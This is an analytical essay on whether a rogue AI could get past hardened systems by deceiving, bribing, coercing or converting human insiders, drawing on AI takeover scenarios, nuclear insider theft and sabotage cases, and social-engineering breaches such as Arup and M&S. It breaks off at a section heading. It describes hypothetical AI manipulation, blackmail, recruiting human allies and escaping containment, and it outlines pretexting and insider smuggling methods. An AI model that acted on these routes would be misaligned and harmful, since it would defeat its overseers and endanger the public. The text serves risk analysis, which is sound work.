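# Human persuasion and recruited insiders as a way around technical defenses against rogue AI

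## The argument that people are the way around a hardened system

Technical defenses keep unauthorized people and programs out of a system, but they do much less to stop authorized people from misusing it. Even if a water treatment plant has flawless control software and a network no outsider can reach, an operator can still change how much chlorine goes into the supply as part of the job, and the software will carry out the change. An attacker who wants to poison the water does not need to break the software if the operator is willing to raise the dose.

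Writers on AI risk have applied the old security argument that people are the way around a hardened system to rogue AI. A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its operators did not intend and resists correction. One defense against it is hardening, which means changing a system in advance so that an attack is less likely to succeed, for example by fixing software bugs, cutting network links or putting better locks on a laboratory. But every hardened system still has a human layer, made up of the people whose actions can open, override or disable it and the procedures they are supposed to follow. The question is whether a highly capable rogue AI could get through the human layer when it cannot get through anything else, and whether better procedures would stop it.

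An insider is a person with authorized access to a protected system. A witting insider knows they are helping an attacker (though perhaps not that the attacker is an AI), and an unwitting one does not. A coerced insider is a witting one who helps only because of a threat.

The plant operator could end up in any of these positions, depending on the AI's method. The AI could deceive the operator, say with a forged notice that the latest chlorine delivery is at half strength, so that doubling the dose seems careful. It could persuade an operator who fully understands the change that there is a good reason to make it. It could pay the operator, or coerce them, perhaps by threatening to publish something private. It could also convert the operator to a cause, and a convert may look for ways to help without being asked. These five methods mix in practice, and some are more likely than others to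 expose the attacker. Bribery is riskier than deception in this respect, because an operator who refuses a bribe has something to report, while one who believes a forged notice doesn't.

### Five premises

Set out in steps, the argument from the human layer runs like this:

1. For every hardened system, there are some people who can open it.
2. A rogue AI could get some of those people to act for it.
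3. It could do so before anyone exposed it.
4. Rules that require several people to act together, or that require staff to verify orders, would not stop it.
5. Societies cannot spread such rules widely enough.

Hence technical hardening alone does not prevent a takeover, meaning the seizure by AI of control that people cannot win back.

The conclusion about hardening by itself depends only on premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to answer the obvious reply that procedures can protect a system where hardening cannot. The argument also has a gap at the end, because opening one system is far from taking over the world. To close the gap, it needs either a system whose loss would be decisive or a way to open a great many systems.

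Premise 1 is plausible because a system that nobody could operate or repair would be of little use, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds. The "some people" who can open a system may be five people who have to act together, in which case the argument depends mainly on premise 4. Designers can also harden a system against its own staff. An operator can't release a dangerous amount of chlorine through a dosing pump that is too small to deliver it, although someone who can order a bigger pump could get around that limit.

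There is some indirect evidence for premise 2. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive in text than expert humans on policy questions and gifts to charity. Persuading someone to give more to charity is quite different from persuading an operator to poison a town, because giving breaks no rule and puts nobody's job at risk.

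Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. Approaching more insiders raises the chance that one of them agrees to help the AI, but also the chance that one of them reports it. Suppose the AI tries people one at a time, and each person agrees with probability *p*, reports the approach with probability *q*, and otherwise ignores it. Then the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports is at most *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many people there are to try. If 1 percent agree and 5 percent report, that chance is at most one in six. Assessing premise 3 therefore requires knowing how often targets report and whether anybody acts on the reports, as well as how persuasive the AI is.

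This is a toy model, and a capable AI would try to lower *q*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that the AI could build trust with a person before manipulating them, and that the manipulation might only be a nudge toward one of two options the person was already considering. The paper also points out that an AI which expects its developers to shut it down or replace it may accept a high risk of discovery, since it would lose everything by waiting. That would explain why an AI might try, but it would not make the attempt more likely to succeed.

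### How much skill the argument requires

The argument has come in several forms, and they ask for very different amounts of skill from the AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of the later debate. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the book's sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer people toward the actions it prefers. It need not start with all six superpowers, since an AI that was good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. Bostrom's takeover scenario includes a stage of covert preparation, in which the AI makes its long-term plan, pretends to be nice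 and, if necessary, escapes. In an interview excerpted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said that keeping an AI off the internet may help in the early stages, but that the AI might find ways to trick its human gatekeepers because human beings are not secure systems.

This form of the argument comes close to assuming premise 2. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. An AI that skilled at manipulation could surely recruit a plant operator, but it is uncertain whether any AI will be that skilled. The summary quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks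 what follows if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

A forum post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, instead considers how much better than a human persuader an AI would have to be at minimum. It cites cases of so-called AI psychosis, in which people act in the interest of a chatbot persona and in ways that don't fit their earlier behavior. These cases show that current systems can greatly change how some people behave, but not that an AI can do this to a person chosen in advance. An attacker needs to persuade a particular person, the one who has the login.

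In his essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes an argument that depends on the number of AI copies and doesn't require superhuman skill. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever built the system could use it to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and make more copies.

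In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need property of their own because people could otherwise switch off their servers. He expects them to get it by recruiting human allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, as well as sincere promises of good treatment once the AIs are in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to detect.

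Most of these allies are outsiders, closer to hired hands, who do a task for an attacker, often without knowing its purpose. Far more people can rent a server than can open a weapons laboratory, so Karnofsky's version needs only an easier form of premise 2. It also largely avoids premise 1, because the AIs build up a force of their own instead of gaining access to somebody else's. He does include insiders when he suggests that threats might win over political leaders or the heads of AI companies. He also assumes that present-day computer security has many vulnerabilities. If software were well hardened, his AIs could no longer rely on exploiting them, and their recruits would matter more.

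Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about such AI for two decades. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think AIs would first reach into the physical world by getting money and paying people, or by stealing secrets and blackmailing them. Their example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X that asked its audience for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Its donors, however, gave openly and betrayed no employer. Like Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares think that the AI would not need to be superintelligent, and that one on the level of a "moderately genius human" would also win.

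Yudkowsky and Soares have a second argument, which doesn't depend on persuasion in the ordinary sense. In "Can developers just keep the AI in a box?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. Its developers hope to get miraculous new technology from it through her. Because no human could have invented this technology, Alice will have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that readers take this for a claim about manipulating paranoid gatekeepers. They believe that claim too (Yudkowsky once won a bet by talking his way out of the box in a role-play), but their broader point is that an AI that cannot affect the world is safe but useless, and any channel that makes it useful also makes it dangerous.

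Alice's job itself makes her an unwitting insider. This is a problem for opponents of premise 4, because a second person who signs off on a design that neither of them understands adds little protection. But the argument does not apply to the plant operator, who knows what a normal chlorine dose is and doesn't need an AI's advice about it. Some useful AI products also don't require trust. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it. The argument is strongest for things like new organisms or new machines, which may be as hard to check fully as they were to invent.

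A disagreement about how the obstacles are arranged underlies all these forms of the argument. MIRI's *The Problem* describes a superintelligence that hides its intentions and prepares many takeover attempts at once, of which only one has to work. Kraus (2025), reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds that the AI in their fictional takeover has to clear a series of obstacles, each of which people could have made harder. Tighter security at the AI company might have made it harder for the AI to steal a copy of itself, and tighter security at the biology laboratories might have made it harder to start a pandemic. An AI with five independent routes and an even chance on each has a 97 percent chance of succeeding by at least one. If it has to clear five obstacles in a row at the same odds, its chance is 3 percent. A real attempt would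 presumably involve several routes with several obstacles on each. Running many attempts at once also gives the defenders more chances to notice one, which counts against premise 3.

### A weak and a strong version

The argument has a weak and a strong version, and people who make it don't always say which they mean. The weak version is that hardening is less valuable when an AI can also work through people, so a plant with flawless software is safer than one with bad software but less safe than its engineers suppose. The strong version is that hardening is worthless, because an AI that cannot get in through the software will get in through a person.

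Suppose a rogue AI has a chance *h* of getting into a system by technical means and an independent chance *g* of getting in through people. Its total chance of getting in is *h* + *g* − *hg*. Perfect hardening reduces *h* to zero, which lowers the total by *h*(1 − *g*) and leaves *g*. If *h* was 80 percent and *g* is 10 percent, hardening cuts the total risk from 82 percent to 10 percent. If *g* is 90 percent, hardening cuts it only from 98 percent to 90 percent, which may not be worth the money. The weak version of the argument requires only that *g* is above zero, while the strong version requires *g* to stay close to 1 even after defenders have done what they can to lower it.

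In practice *h* and *g* are not independent. Hardening may raise *g*, because attackers who can't find software flaws turn to the staff, or lower it, as the small dosing pump does.

One well-documented case in which an insider defeated sound technical protection is enough to establish the weak version, that *g* is not zero. Figures on how often employees fall for forged messages would help to estimate its size. The strong version requires much more evidence. Its defenders would have to show that recruitment works on vetted people who expect an approach, that few of those people report the approach, and that recruitment still works against a two-person rule (a requirement that two authorized people take part in a sensitive act) and out-of-band verification (checking a request through a separate channel). A history of insider crimes cannot show this by itself, because it mostly records the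 people who said yes. Refusals that led to a report, and crimes that a second keyholder stopped, would be evidence against the strong version.

Experiments on current AI systems can provide some evidence about the weak version of the argument, but they are less useful against the strong version because its defenders can always reply that a later system will be more persuasive. The most useful evidence may therefore concern safeguards that would hold however persuasive the AI became.

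In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater dispute the strong version of the argument because persuasion is not certain to work and an AI relying on it risks detection. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also disputes it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), where he proposes giving people their own AI systems to help them resist a hostile persuader.

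## Insiders: the record of theft and sabotage at nuclear sites

Nuclear sites are a demanding test of premise 1, that every hardened system has people who can open it. They have fences, armed guards, vaults and radiation detectors, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) are the hardest parts of a nuclear bomb to get. Yet Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, find that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other known cases, the material disappeared without anyone noticing, and they think insiders took that too. A US government fact sheet, *Insider Threat to Nuclear and Radiological Materials* (2012), is slightly more cautious and says "almost all known cases."

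The finding is about who commits nuclear thefts. It doesn't show how good the security they got past was, and security varied a great deal from site to site.

### Thefts

One of the best-documented thefts took place at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, an engineer, weighed out highly enriched uranium for the research teams and kept the records of it. *Insider Threats* (Hobbs and Moran, 2015), a handbook of case studies, reports that he began stealing it in May 1992. He would wait until he was alone in the laboratory, fill a small glass vial and carry it home in his bag at the end of the shift. He did this 25 to 30 times over three and a half months, until a jar on his balcony held about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium.

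Smirnov needed no more access than his job gave him. Luch apparently had no cameras in the laboratory and no rule against working alone with the uranium, and it had no radiation detectors at its exits. Its accounts allowed for losses of around 3 percent, and Smirnov took about 1 percent a month. If those figures are right, some 43 kilograms a month passed through the laboratory, and he could have taken more than a kilogram a month without exceeding that allowance. The institute didn't know anything was missing. Police found the uranium by accident when they arrested Smirnov at a railway station along with three neighbors suspected of stealing batteries. He had no buyer but had assumed that foreign firms in Moscow would be interested.

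In 1998 the FSB, Russia's security service, announced that it had foiled a much bigger theft. Several insiders at one of the country's largest nuclear weapons facilities had tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of HEU, potentially enough for a bomb. Bunn and Sagan don't say what access the plotters had, which safeguards they expected to beat or how the FSB discovered them. The FSB had an interest in advertising a success, but if its account is right, investigators stopped the plot before any uranium left the facility.

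A detector stopped a smaller theft at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States in 2009. Alex Maestas, a technician, tried to walk out with a piece of plutonium-contaminated gold worth about $2,000. He had first tested it on a hand-and-foot monitor. That monitor senses only alpha radiation, which the gold probably blocked, so it raised no alarm. A second monitor, which also senses beta and gamma radiation, detected the gold's radiation as he left.

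Luch had nothing like the second monitor. Bunn and Sagan describe an expert who carried a manufacturer's own test sample through a monitor of that kind undetected in three tries out of five, but even that monitor would probably have caught Smirnov. With a 60 percent chance of getting through each time, he would have had about a three in a million chance of getting through 25 times in a row. This assumes that the trips are independent, and an insider may be able to choose times when detection is less likely. Everyone at a Russian institute that Bunn visited in the mid-2000s knew that staff switched off the more sensitive of its two monitors on Thursdays, when radioactive exhaust from the building next door triggered it.

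The form of the material also affects how easily insiders can steal it. Bunn (2017), in *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, notes that nearly all the known thefts of HEU and plutonium involved powders and other bulk material, which a person can remove a little at a time. A fuel assembly that is too heavy to carry and easy to count is much harder to steal. Using such assemblies protects a site against its own staff, as the small dosing pump does at the water plant. Armed guards are less useful against insiders, because in the known thefts no site's response force went into action before the thief had finished.

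Some insiders went beyond the access they had. David Learned Dale, a temporary worker at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, got in late one evening in January 1979 by showing a Florida driver's license, which had the same blue background as a permanent employee's badge. He drove through a gap where maintenance workers had removed a gate, went through a door with a faulty lock and left with two cans of low-enriched uranium powder. He then wrote a letter by hand demanding $100,000 for its return. The FBI matched the handwriting within days and recovered the cans from a field. Dale had limited formal access, but he knew which checks were weak, so a list of people authorized to use a system can leave out some who are able to get into it.

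The most damaging nuclear insider may have been Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who stole information. In 1974, while employed by a Dutch subcontractor, he spent 16 days translating secret designs for uranium centrifuges at an enrichment plant in Almelo. His clearance didn't cover this, but his employer needed a translator and seems to have ignored the rules. Khan took original documents home, and a colleague reported him three times for keeping restricted material there, but the reports led to no official investigation. He left for Pakistan in December 1975, used the designs in its nuclear weapons program, and later supplied the technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Hardly anything limited the harm. Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister, so he didn't have Smirnov's trouble finding a customer, and inventory checks can't detect that a document has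 been copied.

### Sabotage

Sabotage can require less of an insider than theft, since one act may be enough and nothing has to leave the site. In December 1982, Rodney Wilkinson planted four limpet mines at the Koeberg nuclear power plant near Cape Town, two of them on the heads of the reactor vessels. He had worked there as a laborer before the plant rehired him as a safety officer, apparently without vetting him. Between the two jobs, he took stolen plans of the site to the African National Congress (ANC), the movement fighting apartheid, for others to use in an attack. The ANC checked both the plans and Wilkinson, then persuaded him to carry out the attack himself, though he was reluctant at first.

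Wilkinson rehearsed by smuggling in bottles of whisky and vodka, according to Hobbs and Moran. A guard caught him at least once and let him off with a warning. He drove the mines through the perimeter one by one in a hidden compartment of his car and carried them through an inner gate under his clothes. Near the reactors he had to undress and put on protective clothing, so he passed each mine through a plastic diaphragm that kept the air clean and picked it up on the other side. The explosions did about $50 million of damage and delayed the plant by 18 months. Managers had identified 16 December, two days before the mines went off, as a likely date for an ANC attack.

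The explosions released no radiation because the attackers deliberately struck before the reactors had any fuel. Wilkinson also set the fuses for a weekend, when few people would be on site. We can't expect the same restraint from an attacker who wants mass casualties or doesn't care about them.

In 2012, engine coolant was found in the oil system of a diesel generator at San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California. The plant's diesel generators supply emergency power if it loses its outside supply, and this one would have failed if needed. The harm was limited because the reactors were shut down at the time and the coolant was found before the plant needed the generator. An internal investigation found evidence of possible tampering. Bunn and Sagan call this apparent insider sabotage but name no culprit, so all we can say about access is that someone could reach the generator and put coolant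 in it unobserved.

Two years later, in August 2014, someone at the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium opened a locked valve and drained the turbine's lubricant. The turbine overheated, the plant stood idle for months, and the damage came to about $200 million, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, a set of training slides (Bunn and Sagan, 2018). Investigators never established who did it. The culprit evidently had access to the valve, and any entry controls in the area didn't reveal who had been there. The plant's layout limited the harm, because wrecking the turbine this way could not release radioactivity.

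The investigation also found that Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's weld inspector, had left in late 2012 to fight for terrorists in Syria. He had clearance for the plant's vital areas, where sabotage could cause a major radioactive release. Camp and Williams's *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation* lists a possible extremist link to the Doel sabotage, but Bunn states that Boughalab was not involved and suspects a labor dispute. A labor dispute seems more likely, because terrorists would have wanted publicity and a more dangerous target.

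A study by the US nuclear regulator counted 32 earlier, possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. Premise 1 holds in these cases, in that staff at all the sites could reach something valuable. But most of the successful insiders exploited weak internal controls, while the technician at Los Alamos faced a working control and failed. The cases are therefore poor evidence that insiders can defeat security at a site that has taken the insider threat seriously.

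### Who insiders are and why they act

Bunn and Sagan report that guards were responsible for 41 percent of the insider thefts in one database covering guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. Guards may simply make up much of the staff at such places, so the figure doesn't prove that they are less honest than other employees. But hiring more guards also adds insiders who could get around the site's security.

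An insider's rank is a poor guide to whether they are a threat. Camp and Williams compare seven public cases at nuclear and radiological sites, and the insiders included temporary workers and a factory director. A senior insider can recruit unwilling helpers by giving orders. The director, who ran a Russian isotope plant, ordered his staff to falsify customs forms to disguise what they were shipping.

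The usual motive is money. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, summarizes a 1990 study in which Bruce Hoffman and colleagues at RAND examined 62 insider crimes in other industries. Money motivated 85 percent of the insiders who worked with outsiders, 92 percent of those who conspired with other insiders, and 68 percent of those who acted alone. Most of the remaining lone insiders were emotionally disturbed, often by anger at their employer. Camp and Williams find a financial motive in five of their seven cases, three of which followed the economic collapse of the Soviet Union. The sums could be small, so an employer who watches for sudden wealth would miss some insiders. Smirnov wanted a stove and a refrigerator, and Dale hoped to take his girlfriend out to dinner.

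Espionage offers a larger sample. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US defense research center PERSEREC, covers 209 Americans. "Divided loyalties" here means putting another country or a cause ahead of the United States.

| Began spying | People | Main motive: money | Main motive: divided loyalties | Volunteered | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service |
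|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 51% | 39% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 64% | 20% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 59% | 24% |

Loyalty to another country or cause has thus become nearly as common a motive as money. An earlier PERSEREC study, from 2008, found a much sharper change. Schouten reports that only 7 percent of those who began after 1990 spied for money alone, compared with 74 percent in the 1980s, while 57 percent acted from divided loyalties. The 2008 percentages seem to count only spies with a single motive, because Herbig's data give very similar figures for the 1980s when counted that way. For her later group, the same method gives 32 percent for money and 41 percent for divided loyalties, but this count covers 22 people. Herbig also notes that the later study includes more kinds of offense, such as leaks and breaches of export control, which may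 account for part of the change.

The last two columns matter more than the motives for premise 2, that a rogue AI could get some insiders to act for it. Since 1990, 59 percent of the spies volunteered and 41 percent were recruited, but friends and relatives did much of the recruiting. Foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of all the spies. Heuer, a US government security researcher, similarly reports that about 75 percent of cleared Americans arrested over an earlier 20-year period had either volunteered or joined through a close friend who had. He adds that foreign buyers have trouble finding a willing seller because they have to search in secret.

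A rogue AI would have the same trouble, and it could expect fewer volunteers. People who volunteer to spy need somebody to approach. They most often began by contacting an embassy, which an AI in hiding doesn't have. The true share of volunteers may be lower than the figures suggest, though, because the FBI watches the embassies they go to, and a carefully chosen recruit could be harder to catch.

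An AI could also pretend to be a more familiar kind of customer. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, knowingly passed secrets to Tai Shen Kuo, but he believed they were going to Taiwan when Kuo was sending them to China. Kuo won him over with dinners and trips to Las Vegas, and an AI would need a human accomplice to do that.

### Screening and unreported warnings

Employers screen workers to keep unreliable people away from dangerous materials. The US military does this for nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which certifies people as fit for the work. Schouten cites a 1991 study of the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where just over a fifth of 5,000 service members were certified. Within one year, certified members were responsible for two murders, a murder-suicide and another suicide. The program should have made such violence less likely,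 although none of these acts was an attack on the weapons.

A check at hiring also reveals little about what an employee will do years later. Smirnov had long been a trusted worker when he began to steal. Boughalab's family reported that he became radical after he got his clearance, and Bunn observes that such a change often takes months, while employers repeat their checks only every few years. Screening should work better against bribery and conversion than against deception or coercion, because an honest operator with no debts can still believe a forged notice, and a loyal one may give in to a threat against their family.

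An insider's coworkers often notice warning signs. In a study of 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders, supervisors or coworkers had seen worrying behavior beforehand in 97 percent, but the organizations had ignored it. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of his fellow union members did. Yemeni authorities later arrested him over alleged involvement with al-Qaeda.

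People who notice warning signs mostly stay silent for ordinary reasons. They don't want to inform on a friend, or they aren't sure what they saw. Each incident looks harmless by itself, and reporting it can mean a lot of work. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Removing an officer was slow, and the army was short of psychiatrists. Some officers also feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. Hasan was about to transfer, so his superiors could pass the problem to his next post by writing him a good review. At a Russian isotope plant where nine employees were stealing together, coworkers who knew about it said there was no other way to make money.

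Managers also have a more defensible reason for ignoring warnings, since most of them are false. The 97 percent comes from looking back at people who turned out to be saboteurs. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is planning an attack and certain to behave oddly, and 5 percent of the others behave just as oddly for other reasons. A manager who investigated everyone who behaved oddly would look into about 500 innocent people for each guilty one. After a few dozen fruitless inquiries, many managers would stop. Guards at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee did much the same in 2012, when a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through the fences and hammered on the wall of a building full of HEU before anyone came to look.

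This evidence is only partly relevant to premise 3, that an AI could recruit someone before anyone exposed it. It concerns reports about a colleague's behavior, whereas *q* in the earlier model was the chance that a person reports an approach made to them. Reporting a stranger who offers a bribe is easier than reporting a friend, and the evidence of wrongdoing is clearer, so *q* may well be higher than these cases suggest. But once an insider has agreed to help, the AI can expect some protection from other people's reluctance to report that insider.

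### How rare betrayal is

The finding that insiders were behind every nuclear theft gives the share of thefts that involve insiders. Premise 2 depends on the chance that a given insider will betray the site if asked, which can be a very different number. If fences and guards kept out every outsider, insiders would commit all the remaining thefts, even if only one employee in a million ever stole anything.

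Nobody has published the numbers needed to calculate a rate for nuclear sites, but a rough one is possible for American spies. Of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group, 44 percent held no current security clearance, which leaves about 38 who did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* counts 4,917,751 people with clearances in October of that year. If the total was about the same throughout the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, there was one known offender a year for every 3.4 million cleared people. The true average was probably lower than the 2012 figure, and an average half as large would double the rate.

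Undetected cases would raise the rate further. Luch never noticed that its uranium was missing, and the thief was caught by chance at a railway station, so other thieves may have escaped. If investigators miss nine offenders for every one they find, the rate is one in 340,000 cleared people a year, and a site with 1,000 cleared staff could expect a spy about once every 340 years. An attacker who needs somebody at one particular site has a much harder task than one who can use any cleared person in the country.

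But a low rate of betrayal doesn't show that insiders are hard to recruit, because few of them may ever get an offer. Foreign services recruited about a quarter of the known spies, or roughly one recruit a year for every 14 million cleared people. If they approached one in 100,000 cleared people each year, about one approach in 140 succeeded. If they approached one in a million, about one in 14 did. An AI that could make thousands of tailored approaches at once would increase the number of offers, so past rates of betrayal would be a poor guide to how many people would accept.

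Some evidence suggests that recruiting nuclear staff is hard. Thomas Hegghammer and Andreas Hoelstad Dæhli studied the writings and actions of jihadist groups, which have often used insiders in other settings. Drawing on this work, Bunn and Sagan report that there were no known cases of jihadists actively recruiting insiders for nuclear theft or sabotage, and Schouten reports that the difficulty of recruiting them seems to have deterred terrorists. This counts against the idea that any determined attacker can find a willing insider. A record of failed attempts would be stronger evidence, because groups that never asked anyone never learned how many people would have refused. Koeberg is the only sabotage case in this section in which an outside organization clearly persuaded an insider to act, and there the insider had approached the organization first.

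## Deception: how social engineering gets into computer systems

An attacker who wants to bribe or convert an insider has to find someone willing to betray an employer, and such people seem to be scarce. Deception avoids that search because it works on loyal people. A help-desk worker who resets a password for a caller with the right name and staff number believes they are doing their job. A background check would find nothing on this worker or on the plant operator who believes the forged notice, and neither has a reason to report anything until the deception is discovered. In the earlier model of recruitment, deception works mainly by lowering *q*, the chance that the target reports the approach.

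Social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving the people who run or use it, usually has four stages. First, the attacker learns who works at the target organization, who can grant access and what an ordinary request looks like. Second, the attacker prepares a pretext, a false story about who is asking and why. Third, the attacker makes the request, usually for something the employee does every week, such as resetting a password or paying an invoice. Finally, the attacker uses the access gained, often to reach systems that the deceived person could not have opened.

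Defenders may have little time to react once the attacker is in. Some groups specialize in getting in and pass the access to a second group, which does the damage. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, reports a median time between entry and handover of 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

The *2026 DBIR*, the latest annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the US telecoms company Verizon, distinguishes two kinds of deception. In phishing, the attacker sends a message and waits for the target to act. In pretexting, the attacker talks to the target by phone or exchanges messages with them, and can answer their doubts. Pretexting has been expensive because a skilled person has to spend time on each target. An AI that can hold a conversation removes most of that cost.

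### The Arup video call

In January 2024, criminals used a fake video meeting to take HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office joined a call with what appeared to be the firm's Britain-based chief financial officer and several other colleagues. According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), everyone else on the call was an impersonation. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used deepfakes to imitate them.

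Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts at first but put them aside. According to Dezeen, he felt reassured because the other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. He made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts on the fake finance chief's instructions, and discovered the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

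The extra faces seem to have been important, because people naturally find a whole meeting of familiar colleagues harder to doubt than one person on a screen. But several colleagues are better evidence than one only if they are independent of one another, and here the same criminals controlled all of them.

WebJosh's *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* reports a spokesperson's statement that the attack had not compromised any of Arup's internal systems. The case is therefore poor evidence about how attackers get into hardened networks, but it is a real example of the plant operator's situation, in which an employee with the right authority carries out the harmful act.

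### The attack on Marks and Spencer

Attackers broke into the computer systems of the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) in April 2025. GDN Online reported that the chief executive, Stuart Machin, said the attackers had been unable to get through the company's digital defenses and had turned to social engineering, entering through a third party. His account closely fits the argument that attackers can get around strong technical defenses by deceiving people. It is also the account that reflects best on M&S's security, so it needs checking against other evidence.

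The M&S chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the attackers got in on 17 April by "sophisticated impersonation." He said they posed as a particular person and had that person's details, so they did more than just ask for a new password.

Press reports suggest that the hackers targeted a help desk. Carrier Management (2025), relaying a report by the technology site BleepingComputer, describes hackers who posed as employees of M&S and the Co-op, two British retailers, and convinced the IT help desks to reset those employees' passwords. The Independent's *M&S hackers tricked IT help desk workers to access company systems* places the password reset at the Co-op and mentions only a "similar tactic" at M&S, so it is uncertain exactly what the hackers requested at M&S.

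It is also uncertain who received it. One source told Reuters that the attackers got in through Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian contractor, which declined to comment. Teiss' *M&S ends IT service desk contract with Tata Consultancy Services* reports that the contractor ran the M&S service desk until its contract ended that July, which doesn't establish that the contractor's staff were at fault.

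M&S discovered the intruders on the afternoon of 19 April, two days after they got in, and held its first crisis meeting at ten that night. The intruders did not contact the company directly until about a week after the break-in. Norman believed that the attack involved DragonForce, a ransomware operation (ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays). He declined to tell the committee whether M&S had paid. The company shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack, and these shutdowns caused part of the disruption.

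The shops stayed open, but M&S suspended online clothing orders for seven weeks, according to Retail Gazette's *Marks & Spencer expects return to profit growth after cyber attack* (2026). Norman estimated that each week without online sales cost roughly £10 million in profit, and that the total would be £300 million before insurance and other recoveries. M&S's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows that adjusted profit fell 23.8 percent, or about £210 million, even with £100 million from insurers included. The company recorded another £131 million of incident costs separately. Norman's £300 million estimate seems to have been about right, though some of the fall in profit may have had other causes.

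M&S had tripled its cybersecurity staff to 80 and doubled its security spending over two or three years, and it required a second proof of identity besides a password. But it also had old, closely connected systems, which made it hard to confine an intruder to one part of the network. The attackers got in by deception, but the design of the network helps explain why the break-in was so costly. The same deception might have caused only a few days' trouble on a better-divided network.

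The attackers do not seem to have needed extraordinary abilities. *UK Arrests Four in 'Scattered Spider' Ransom Group* (Krebs, 2025) reports that in July 2025 police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and Harrods. Scattered Spider is an English-speaking group known for impersonating employees when contacting IT help desks. In 2026, two of its key members, aged 18 and 20, pleaded guilty to a different attack, on London's transport authority (Krebs, 2026, *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*).

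If people barely out of school can do this to large companies, an AI doesn't need superpersuasion to do it. This strongly supports premise 2 for ordinary companies, though a weapons laboratory presumably doesn't reset passwords over the phone for any caller who knows an employee's details. The evidence is mixed on premise 3, that the AI could succeed before anyone exposed it. M&S found the intruders within two days, but the intruders had already done most of the damage by the time they made themselves known.

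### How many break-ins begin with deception

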